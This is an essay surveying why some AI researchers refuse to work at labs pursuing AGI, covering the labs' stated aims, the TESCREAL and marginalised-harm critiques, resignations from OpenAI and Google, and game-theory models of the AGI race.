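# Why some AI researchers decline to work at companies pursuing artificial general intelligence

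## What frontier labs aim at and how researchers sort themselves in or out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Several of the companies that build today's most capable AI systems have made AGI, or something close to it, their stated aim. Some AI researchers will not work for these companies because they think that nobody should build AGI, or that a field of research should not organise itself around it. They never apply, turn the job down or eventually leave. It is uncertain how many researchers hold these views and how often the views determine where they work.

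Companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are usually called frontier labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and used the term only for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The first four describe aims in their own documents that are similar enough for outsiders to speak of a single race, but the differences matter to someone deciding whether to join.

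### What the companies say they are building

The term "artificial general intelligence" predates the companies now pursuing it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

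OpenAI has committed itself most firmly to the term AGI. In its charter, which it adopted in 2018 and still posts, OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says it will try to build such systems itself, arguing that nobody can steer AGI's effects through policy and safety advocacy alone, without also working at the cutting edge. It also worries that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions, and promises that if a safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help.

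OpenAI has since changed how it describes AGI. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the mission in *Our principles*, but left AGI undefined and wrote of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted this as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power. That reading now looks premature, because six weeks later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed three current goals that included "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, along with an automated AI researcher and a faster-growing economy. They added that they do not want a future in which AI automates everything. This is in slight tension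 with OpenAI's charter, which measures AGI by its superiority at paid work, although an AI system that can do a job need not be used to do it.

Google DeepMind is less insistent about AGI. Its *Finding humour in AI* page gives its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", without mentioning AGI. Elsewhere on its site, the company describes AI, "and ultimately" AGI, as the possible source of one of history's greatest transformations, and says that DeepMind started in 2010 with the aim of building general AI systems. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and write that it could arrive within the coming years.

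The phrase "as capable as humans" doesn't specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and propose one that divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would score a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system that beats the sample's median on all ten matches at least half of these people, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly any of them. "Human-level" could describe either system, despite the large difference in ability.

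Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives its mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* uses the phrase "advanced AI". The company's president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that AGI had become a "funny term" because by some definitions AI had already passed it, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

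Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" and gives it the most demanding definition in this section. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still used the phrase in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, and thought such AI likely if current trends hold for only another year or two.

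Anthropic's mission differs in kind from OpenAI's. Anthropic more or less assumes that transformative AI will arrive, and its goal is to make the transition safe. It describes its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. A researcher could accept that bet and take a job there while wishing that nobody were building such AI.

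Meta describes its goal as superintelligence, a stronger term than AGI. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a note of July 2025, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised superintelligence for each individual. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, by his account, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay he published in August 2026, describes superintelligence "beyond human capacity" as a tool for invention but does not formally define it. Critics derided the essay as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg also writes that he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, an objection that opponents of AGI could also make.

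These definitions differ in substance. A system that could do every desk job but could not nurse a patient or mend a roof might meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, depending on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical. A machine that answered any question better than an expert but acted only when asked would be "generally smarter than humans" without being "highly autonomous". So a researcher who refuses to "work on AGI" may be refusing different things at different companies. Someone who dislikes the idea of machines replacing human labour disagrees directly with OpenAI's charter, whereas Zuckerberg at least professes to share the dislike. Researchers who fear losing control of machines more capable than their makers have much the same objection to all four companies.

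### Four points at which people sort themselves

Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to join or leave a group, so that its members come to differ from everyone else. It can affect surveys such as the one by Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers to talk. Only 25 agreed, and the other 157 may not think the same way. Self-selection also affects who works at frontier labs. Lab researchers told the same interviewers that "deep believers" often move there from universities. This sorting is far from complete, since one lab researcher also said that some people at the labs don't believe in AGI. Researchers also sort themselves between labs. One joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation on safety, according to The State of AI, a small news site.

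A researcher who objects to a lab's aim can drop out at four points, and the evidence this leaves for others to examine varies greatly from one point to the next.

The earliest way researchers sort themselves out is by never applying. A doctoral student who dislikes the pursuit of AGI may choose to work on medical imaging or climate models instead. She may never tell anyone why, and after ten years in another field she may not remember AGI as the reason. People like her leave no record with employers and almost none in public, so there is hardly any way to count them without asking a broad sample of researchers directly.

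Outsiders learn that a candidate refused an offer only if someone tells them. The company may keep a private note of the reason the candidate gave, which may not be the real one.

Resignation is much easier to see. Career profiles show that a person has moved, some leavers publish a statement, and journalists keep count. The reasons for it are harder to establish. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that the company's staff on AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 to about 16 within months. Her source for the figures, their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, could not speak to everyone's motives, but his impression was of people "individually giving up".

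The last of the four points is dismissal after dissent. Here the company does the selecting, but the point still belongs with the others because the employee chose to object, sometimes knowing the likely consequence, and the lab again ends up with one fewer person who disagrees. These cases can leave the fullest record of the four and also the most contested, because the employer and the former employee give different reasons for the dismissal.

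Everyone who resigns or loses a job at a lab once agreed to work there, so their objections were either absent at the start or weak enough to live with. Researchers who reject the goal of building AGI outright are the most likely never to have applied. A count of resignations will therefore tend to include many people who fell out with a company over how it behaved and few who thought from the beginning that it should not exist, whatever the proportions are among researchers at large.

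### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how people respond when they disagree with an organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and pressing for change through argument, complaint or protest. Exit is simple, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong, and they lose the people who cared enough to notice. Voice gives them more information, but it takes more effort and works only if somebody listens. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave and so gives voice a chance to work.

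About half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, Kokotajlo told Goldman. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks. If he was right, this made speaking up inside the company less useful and leaving more attractive. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company regarded rigorous debate about risk as crucial. After leaving, when they had less to lose, Kokotajlo and another former employee wrote to a Californian state senator to criticise OpenAI's opposition to the senator's AI safety bill.

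Researchers who never apply to a frontier lab avoid work they object to, but they also have no colleagues there to persuade and no meetings to speak up in. Much of the argument between objectors and their critics is about whether this is a good trade-off.

### Goal, conduct and other motives

People avoid or leave the labs for several kinds of reasons, which are easy to confuse. A goal objection holds that nobody should pursue AGI, or that it should not be the aim of AI research. A conduct objection holds that a company pursues its aim badly, for example too fast, too secretly, or for the wrong customers. Other reasons are the ordinary ones people have for choosing or changing jobs.

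Three hypothetical researchers illustrate how reasons for declining or leaving can differ. Ana thinks no one should build a machine that can do most human work, so she turns down an offer and would do the same even if the company were kinder, slower and more open. Ben wants AGI to be built, but resigns because his employer cut short the safety tests on a new model to meet a launch date. Chloe leaves because she wants to publish her results and a start-up has offered her equity, though she has no complaint about the goal or the tests.

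Objections to a company's conduct can be distinguished from objections to its goal by asking what would have to change for the person to take the job. If better behaviour by the company would be enough, the objection was to its conduct. If more money or freedom would be enough, it was neither kind. If the person would accept only if the company gave up its aim, the objection was to the goal. Few people answer this question publicly, and some would struggle to answer it even privately. The distinction is also less clear when someone says a company is moving "too fast". This can mean that the company should add three months of testing, or that nobody should build AGI until someone has solved problems that may take decades. The second is formally an objection to conduct, but for anyone choosing a job this year it has the same effect as rejecting the goal.

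Pay also makes researchers' moves between labs harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 to attract leading researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. When someone accepts such an offer, their career profile shows the move but not whether the old employer's aims influenced it.

Objections to the goal of AGI take four main forms. One is that AGI would harm people marginalised by factors such as race, gender, disability, poverty or country, while mostly benefiting those who already have plenty. Another is that the pursuit of AGI is a zero-sum race, in which everyone else loses what the winning company or country gains. A third is that AGI could be catastrophic because systems more capable than people might escape human control, which could lead to extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The fourth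 is that AGI is the wrong scientific aim, either too vague to guide research or too narrow an idea of what AI is for.

One person may hold several of these objections. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) interviews three people who worked on a paper urging the field to give up AGI as its guiding goal. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, made the scientific objection that the term has no concrete meaning and crowds out other work, such as technology to assist people. In the same answers, she and her co-author Eryk Salvaggio objected that talk of AGI serves those who already hold power. A researcher who has both complaints and turns down a job may not know which one decided it, and has no need to work it out.

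## The objection that AGI harms marginalised groups

Critics who object to AGI on behalf of marginalised groups are mostly concerned with the damage companies already do in pursuing it, rather than with what a finished AGI would do, and some of the best known doubt that anyone is close to building one. They argue that the damage falls mainly on people with little power, and that talk of a coming superintelligence helps the companies avoid answering for it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this case in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday.

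### Gebru and Torres on where the goal came from

Gebru and Torres ask how AGI became a goal of AI research at all. They answer that seven overlapping movements made it one, and TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names. Torres explained the letters in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in 2023, roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to enhance human beings, for example with far longer lives or new senses.
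- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and is now mostly defunct.
- Singularitarianism expects technological progress to outrun human comprehension, perhaps through AI that improves itself, and to bring about abundance.
- Cosmism looks forward to people merging with technology and leaving biology behind.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better.
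- Effective altruism tries to calculate how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives priority to the far future, because most of the people who could ever live would live then.

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven TESCREAL movements descend from eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and describes two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter human traits within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two, largely through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Gebru and Torres, the other six movements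 grew out of transhumanism or alongside it and inherited eugenic attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who listed among possible threats to humanity's future that less intellectually talented people might have more children than others.

These movements are connected to AGI through the people who started the AI companies. Shane Legg came up with the term AGI for a book by Ben Goertzel, who had been an Extropian and wrote a cosmist manifesto. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Legg and Demis Hassabis both had a long history in these circles before they co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Torres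 accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks the profit motive is at most half of the explanation, and that without these ideologies almost nobody would be talking about AGI now. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold such views.

### Whether anyone can test a system with no defined use

Their second main argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that AGI can't be properly tested for safety. An engineer who builds a system for a known job can list the conditions it will meet, test it under them, and tell people where not to use it. Nobody can write such a list for AGI, because it is meant to do whatever people ask. The paper's abstract concludes that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, gave Hendrix the contrasting example of a tool that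 only diagnoses disease, whose makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling it.

This argument counts heavily against releasing a general system to the public, but less heavily against building one. A hospital that wants a general chatbot to summarise patients' notes can test it on that task, and a lab can check a model for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons. But no lab can certify a model as safe for every use the public finds for it. Measuring the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose would not help much, because a score for memory or reasoning shows what a system can do, not where it is safe to rely on it. Companies usually release chatbots to everyone at once, so people constantly use them in ways that nobody has tested.

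### AGI as a cover for present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), focus more on how the idea of AGI benefits the people who promote it. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term vague and "a means to avoid accountability". They note that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI far more precisely than the charter does, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

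Hanna and Bender mainly argue that claims of AGI "are a cover for abandoning the current social contract". If a machine will soon solve everything, politicians and executives have an excuse to neglect problems they could work on today. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that nobody should worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested that AI can solve homelessness in the state.

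Gebru makes the same complaint about warnings of human extinction. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that executives advertise "superintelligent" systems when they should be discussing faulty ones, and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), others in AI ethics also consider the warnings elitist. They suspect that comfortable people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to affect them.

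In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Research on AI safety, meaning work on problems such as misuse and loss of control, grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. The study's method makes such low counts more likely, because it put each paper into a single class and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics even if its authors also cared about safety. However papers were divided between the two classes, only 254 in the whole collection, fewer than 4 in every 1,000, focused on race.

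Neglect on this scale is real, but it does not show that anyone is using AGI as a cover. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Tegmark was answering a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Someone could say this to change the subject, or because they believe it. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the disagreement is largely about facts. In Brennan's view, people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about that first, whatever their philosophy.

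Hanna and Bender's doubts about what AI can do are also out of date. They mocked the idea that a program trained to predict words could do science, but AI systems now produce original mathematics. Their point about accountability still holds, and may even be more pressing if the systems are powerful.

### How the harm comes about

Large language models learn from text that developers collect mostly from the internet, which Gebru says "represents hegemonic views". She told Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. A model can learn prejudices from such text that nobody meant to teach it. Silva cites, among other cases, a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious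 jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Gebru and Torres connect this to the pursuit of AGI through scale. As Jaiswal summarises the point, developers are less likely to document or understand an enormous dataset.

The models also depend on people who label data, write sample answers and sort through abusive content. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya, whom OpenAI engaged through the outsourcing firm Sama, took home less than two dollars an hour. They labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Gebru told TIME that the industry makes a "concerted effort" to hide such labour, because people like to imagine that no humans are involved. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru (2022) argue that the fight for ethical AI should centre on supporting workers who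 organise across borders. That would address how companies behave, but OpenAI could pay its data workers well and still pursue AGI.

Data centres need a lot of power, and the people who live beside the generators may get little from the product. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits at its Memphis data centre, close to mostly Black neighbourhoods where the air was already polluted. The company maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit. Gebru and Torres say of such effects that the AGI race harms marginalised groups "while depleting resources from these same groups". In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru went further and said that the data centres aren't really necessary. That is consistent with her preference for small systems, but a company that wants AGI could only reply by finding cleaner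 power.

Some of the clearest harms come from surveillance. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women, against less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to footage from a shop. Both kinds of program were narrow. A more capable system could perhaps read messages and watch cameras on a scale that no police force could staff, but the documented cases are not evidence of this.

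The mechanism of harm most closely connected to AGI is concentrated ownership. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and the largest of them bought or funded the others. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer. If AI does most paid work, as OpenAI's charter envisages, income that now goes to workers could go to whoever owns the systems. Hanna and Bender quote the investor Marc Andreessen's prediction that AI will "crash wages" while making goods almost free. Altman has proposed that everyone should own a small share of access to AGI, which Hanna and Bender compare unfavourably to an income. Someone with no savings or wage would depend on that share having value and on its issuer's continued goodwill. The mass poverty that this existing concentration of ownership could cause is so far a forecast.

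The people who stand to lose from the pursuit of AGI have had almost no say in choosing that goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls for more communities and disciplines to help choose research goals, and Eryk Salvaggio, one of its authors, told Hendrix that AGI can substitute for political deliberation. Companies also write their safety frameworks, in which they state what dangers would make them hold back a model, internally and without public consultation, according to Silva, and most of these frameworks contain no threshold for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere, which are not among the five frontier labs.

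### The departures from Google

Several of these critics used to work for Google, and their departures are easy to mistake for resignations over AGI.

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team together. In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental costs and their tendency to reproduce racism. Google demanded that she take her name off it. She refused and set conditions for staying, and in December the company told her it accepted her resignation. TIME notes that Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. On her social media profile, Gebru gives the paper and her efforts to raise awareness of discrimination at work as the reasons, and does not mention AGI.

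Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of its systems. According to press reports at the time, she had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Hanna, who worked on the same team, resigned a year later and published a letter blaming racism in the way the company was organised.

Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, on the anniversary of her exit, and Hanna joined as its director of research. The institute's work includes research on data labour and on the ideologies behind AGI.

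All three departures began as disputes over research freedom and treatment at work, so they are weak evidence that anyone left a lab because of AGI. Gebru also left Google more than two years before she and Torres introduced their acronym in 2023. She had worked in Google's own research division, when DeepMind, the part of the group pursuing AGI, was still a separate company. Google could apparently have kept her by letting her publish and treating its staff better.

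The departures may still have helped to produce the objection. After losing the argument inside Google, Gebru set up an organisation from which she could make it in public. Hirschman's simple contrast between exit and voice leaves out this combination of the two. She now appeals partly to people who have not yet chosen an employer. She told TIME that young computer scientists "might feel like they have to follow this trajectory", and she wants them to ask how technology would develop under a different ideology. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that neither corporations nor the military should fund it.

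### How well the objection stands up

Critics attack the history most. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that some anger is appropriate when a movement is both powerful and often racist. Brennan objects more specifically that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space.

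Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. The label can help an outsider see such shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice what Republicans and Democrats have in common. It is much less useful for explaining who builds AGI, because it covers both people who are racing to build it and people who want to forbid it. Torres calls this a family dispute, which may be right, but we cannot predict which side someone will take from their membership of the family. The ideologies probably help to explain why a few people founded DeepMind in 2010, when there was little money in general AI, but they are much less necessary to explain why large companies invest in it now.

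Even if the movement to build AGI does descend from eugenics, that would not settle whether AGI is a good goal. Galton, a eugenicist, also introduced the idea of statistical correlation, and statisticians still use it. Gebru and Torres answer that the discriminatory attitudes have survived too. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that these attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups". That causal claim is the weak part of this argument, because a model that learns from prejudiced text will tend to reproduce the prejudice even if its developers are committed egalitarians, and gas turbines pollute whatever their owner believes. The evidence for the harms is better than the evidence for the history, and the objection would be stronger if it relied less on the history.

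Defenders of general AI can also say that poorer people want it. The Pulitzer Center cites a survey in which 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share of any country. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, uses an OpenAI model to describe what is in front of the phone's camera. These tools benefit some of the people the objection is about, although the Kenyan figure excludes people without internet access and measures use, not benefit. Sama's workers were also in Kenya, and the Kenyans who get cheap advice from AI may not be the ones who supply cheap labour for it.

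Brennan argues more broadly that technology and economic growth have done more for poor, sick and disabled people than anything else. Half of all children used to die before age 15, and 96% now survive. This is a fair reply to Torres, who has called for slowing or even halting technological innovation, but most of the other critics do not want that. Burrell told Hendrix that AI should solve particular problems in particular fields, and that the choice was never between technology and none. Gebru's favourite example of this approach is Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving languages. It is therefore more useful to compare general systems with many specialised ones. One large advantage of general systems is that they can serve people when nobody would pay to develop a separate tool for their needs. Specialised systems are easier to test, and the community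 that needs them can sometimes own them.

The most damaging reply is that several of these harms have little to do with AGI. The face classifiers and the Detroit software were narrow systems. Another of Silva's cases, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, was also narrow. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used past spending as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm referred too few Black patients. A researcher who turned down OpenAI to work on hospital software could still have built a system with this bias.

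Objections to biased data, low pay and polluting energy are about how companies behave, and they also apply to makers of narrow AI. Two other objections apply to the goal of building AGI itself. The first is that nobody can test a system for unspecified uses. The second is that machines able to do most paid work would give their owners great power. A company that behaved better but still pursued AGI would not remove either problem, which is why Gebru and Torres ask researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

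## The objection that AGI is a zero-sum race

A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the others lose. A poker game among friends is zero-sum, because the players together leave with exactly the money they brought. People who describe the pursuit of AGI this way may be making any of three claims:

- The first company or country to reach AGI will take lasting power from the rest.
- The owners of AGI will gain what workers lose.
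- AGI takes money and talent from other research.

Many prominent people who believe that AGI would give the winner lasting power want to win the race rather than stay out of it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces this view to the belief that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world. A researcher could share that belief and still refuse to help anyone gain such an advantage.

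Some economists support the claim about workers, as do critics of AGI such as Hanna and Bender. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) predicts "a collapse in human wages" as AGI accumulates. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect AI to devalue the skills that many people rely on for a living, although they think a different kind of AI could make skills more valuable.

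Margaret Mitchell complains that AGI crowds out other research, and Acemoglu and colleagues write of an "ideological vision" in computer science that makes AGI the highest pursuit. A researcher's time is zero-sum, since she cannot spend the same hour at a frontier lab and on better hearing aids. Money is much less clearly zero-sum, because investors who expect a return from data centres would probably not have given the same sums to university departments. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, points out that AI spending competes for capital while borrowing is getting more expensive, but she describes high interest rates hurting housebuilding, not science.

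### Two labs and a fixed prize

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race to AGI or develop it slowly, with thorough safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below, and warn that the ranking of these payoffs matters more than their exact size.

| What the labs do | Lab A gets | Lab B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A races, B goes slowly | 4 | 0 | 4 |
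| B races, A goes slowly | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If lab B goes slowly, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It isn't zero-sum, because the labs' combined payoff depends on what they do.

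Suppose two labs, A and B, are competing for a fixed prize of 10, which one of them is certain to win. If they are equally strong, each can expect 5 on average, whether they both race or both go slowly. If A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, its expected winnings rise from 5 to 7 and B's fall from 5 to 3, so the total is still 10.

The difference matters because an agreement can solve the dilemma. If the labs only promise to go slowly, either could still get 4 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, but a penalty can make the promise hold. If any lab that races loses 2, racing against a slow rival brings 2, compared with 3 for going slowly, and racing against a racing rival brings −1, compared with 0 for going slowly. Each lab then does better by going slowly, whatever the other does. When the prize is fixed, no such agreement can make both labs better off, because slowing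 down saves nothing and any improvement in one lab's chances worsens the other's.

A race to AGI that endangers everyone is not zero-sum, even if one winner takes all the benefits, because racing exposes the competing labs to a danger they could both avoid. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race. In the model, the first developer takes nearly the whole market if its AGI does what people intend, and everyone suffers if it does not.

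Some of the people in the race also talk as if it were a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman said that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That could not be true if the race were zero-sum, because any gain for one company would be a loss for the others.

### Adler's equilibrium and Russell's cliff

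Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in late 2024. When he announced this in January 2025, he wrote that "we're stuck in a really bad equilibrium" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In an equilibrium, nobody can do better for themselves by changing course alone. Adler argued that even if one lab wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, perhaps disastrously, and this pushes everyone to speed up. He added that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and that racing made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

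On the day of Adler's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases because the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced an impressive model. A company can bring releases forward without skipping tests, but competition like this is the kind of pressure Adler was describing.

Adler objects to the race between labs more than to the goal of AGI or one company's conduct. He argues that less careful labs can overtake a responsible one, so better behaviour by OpenAI alone would not answer his objection. He did not ask the labs to give up AGI, but hoped they would be candid about the safety regulations needed to stop the race, which would have to apply to all of them. A few months later, he wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that American competition with China "isn't a race; it's something much harder", and that its real endgame was to "contain and verify".

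Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote one of the standard AI textbooks, told the Financial Times that the AGI race was "a race towards the edge of a cliff". In February 2026 he said he believed that the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In an interview that Faggella introduces in *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma and argues that governments must set red lines they can enforce.

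A race toward a cliff has different payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma. If there is a cliff, a lab that races alone gets something far below 0 instead of 4. A lab that believed this would stop without a treaty, whereas a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it understood the situation perfectly. Russell's description of the chief executives makes most sense if they think winning would probably go well but could be ruinous. They would then have reason both to want a general halt and to keep racing until there is one.

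### How much the winner would take

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI could dominate the rest. AI may improve in steps too small for the leader to defeat a rival one step behind. Rivals could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might lose control of it, and then nobody would have the advantage. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

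The change achieves less than they suggest. With the new numbers, a lab whose rival goes slowly gets 3 whether or not it races, and a lab whose rival races still does better by racing. Racing therefore never leaves a lab worse off. A lab would have a positive reason to go slowly only if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3, and even then only if it trusted its rival to go slowly too. Their other argument, that racing provokes rivals who might have held back, is more persuasive. It depends on the race being avoidable, and in July 2025 they thought no race to AGI had started. That is harder to believe now that Bessent says America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

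*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where coming first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both states. Dung is one of the paper's co-authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

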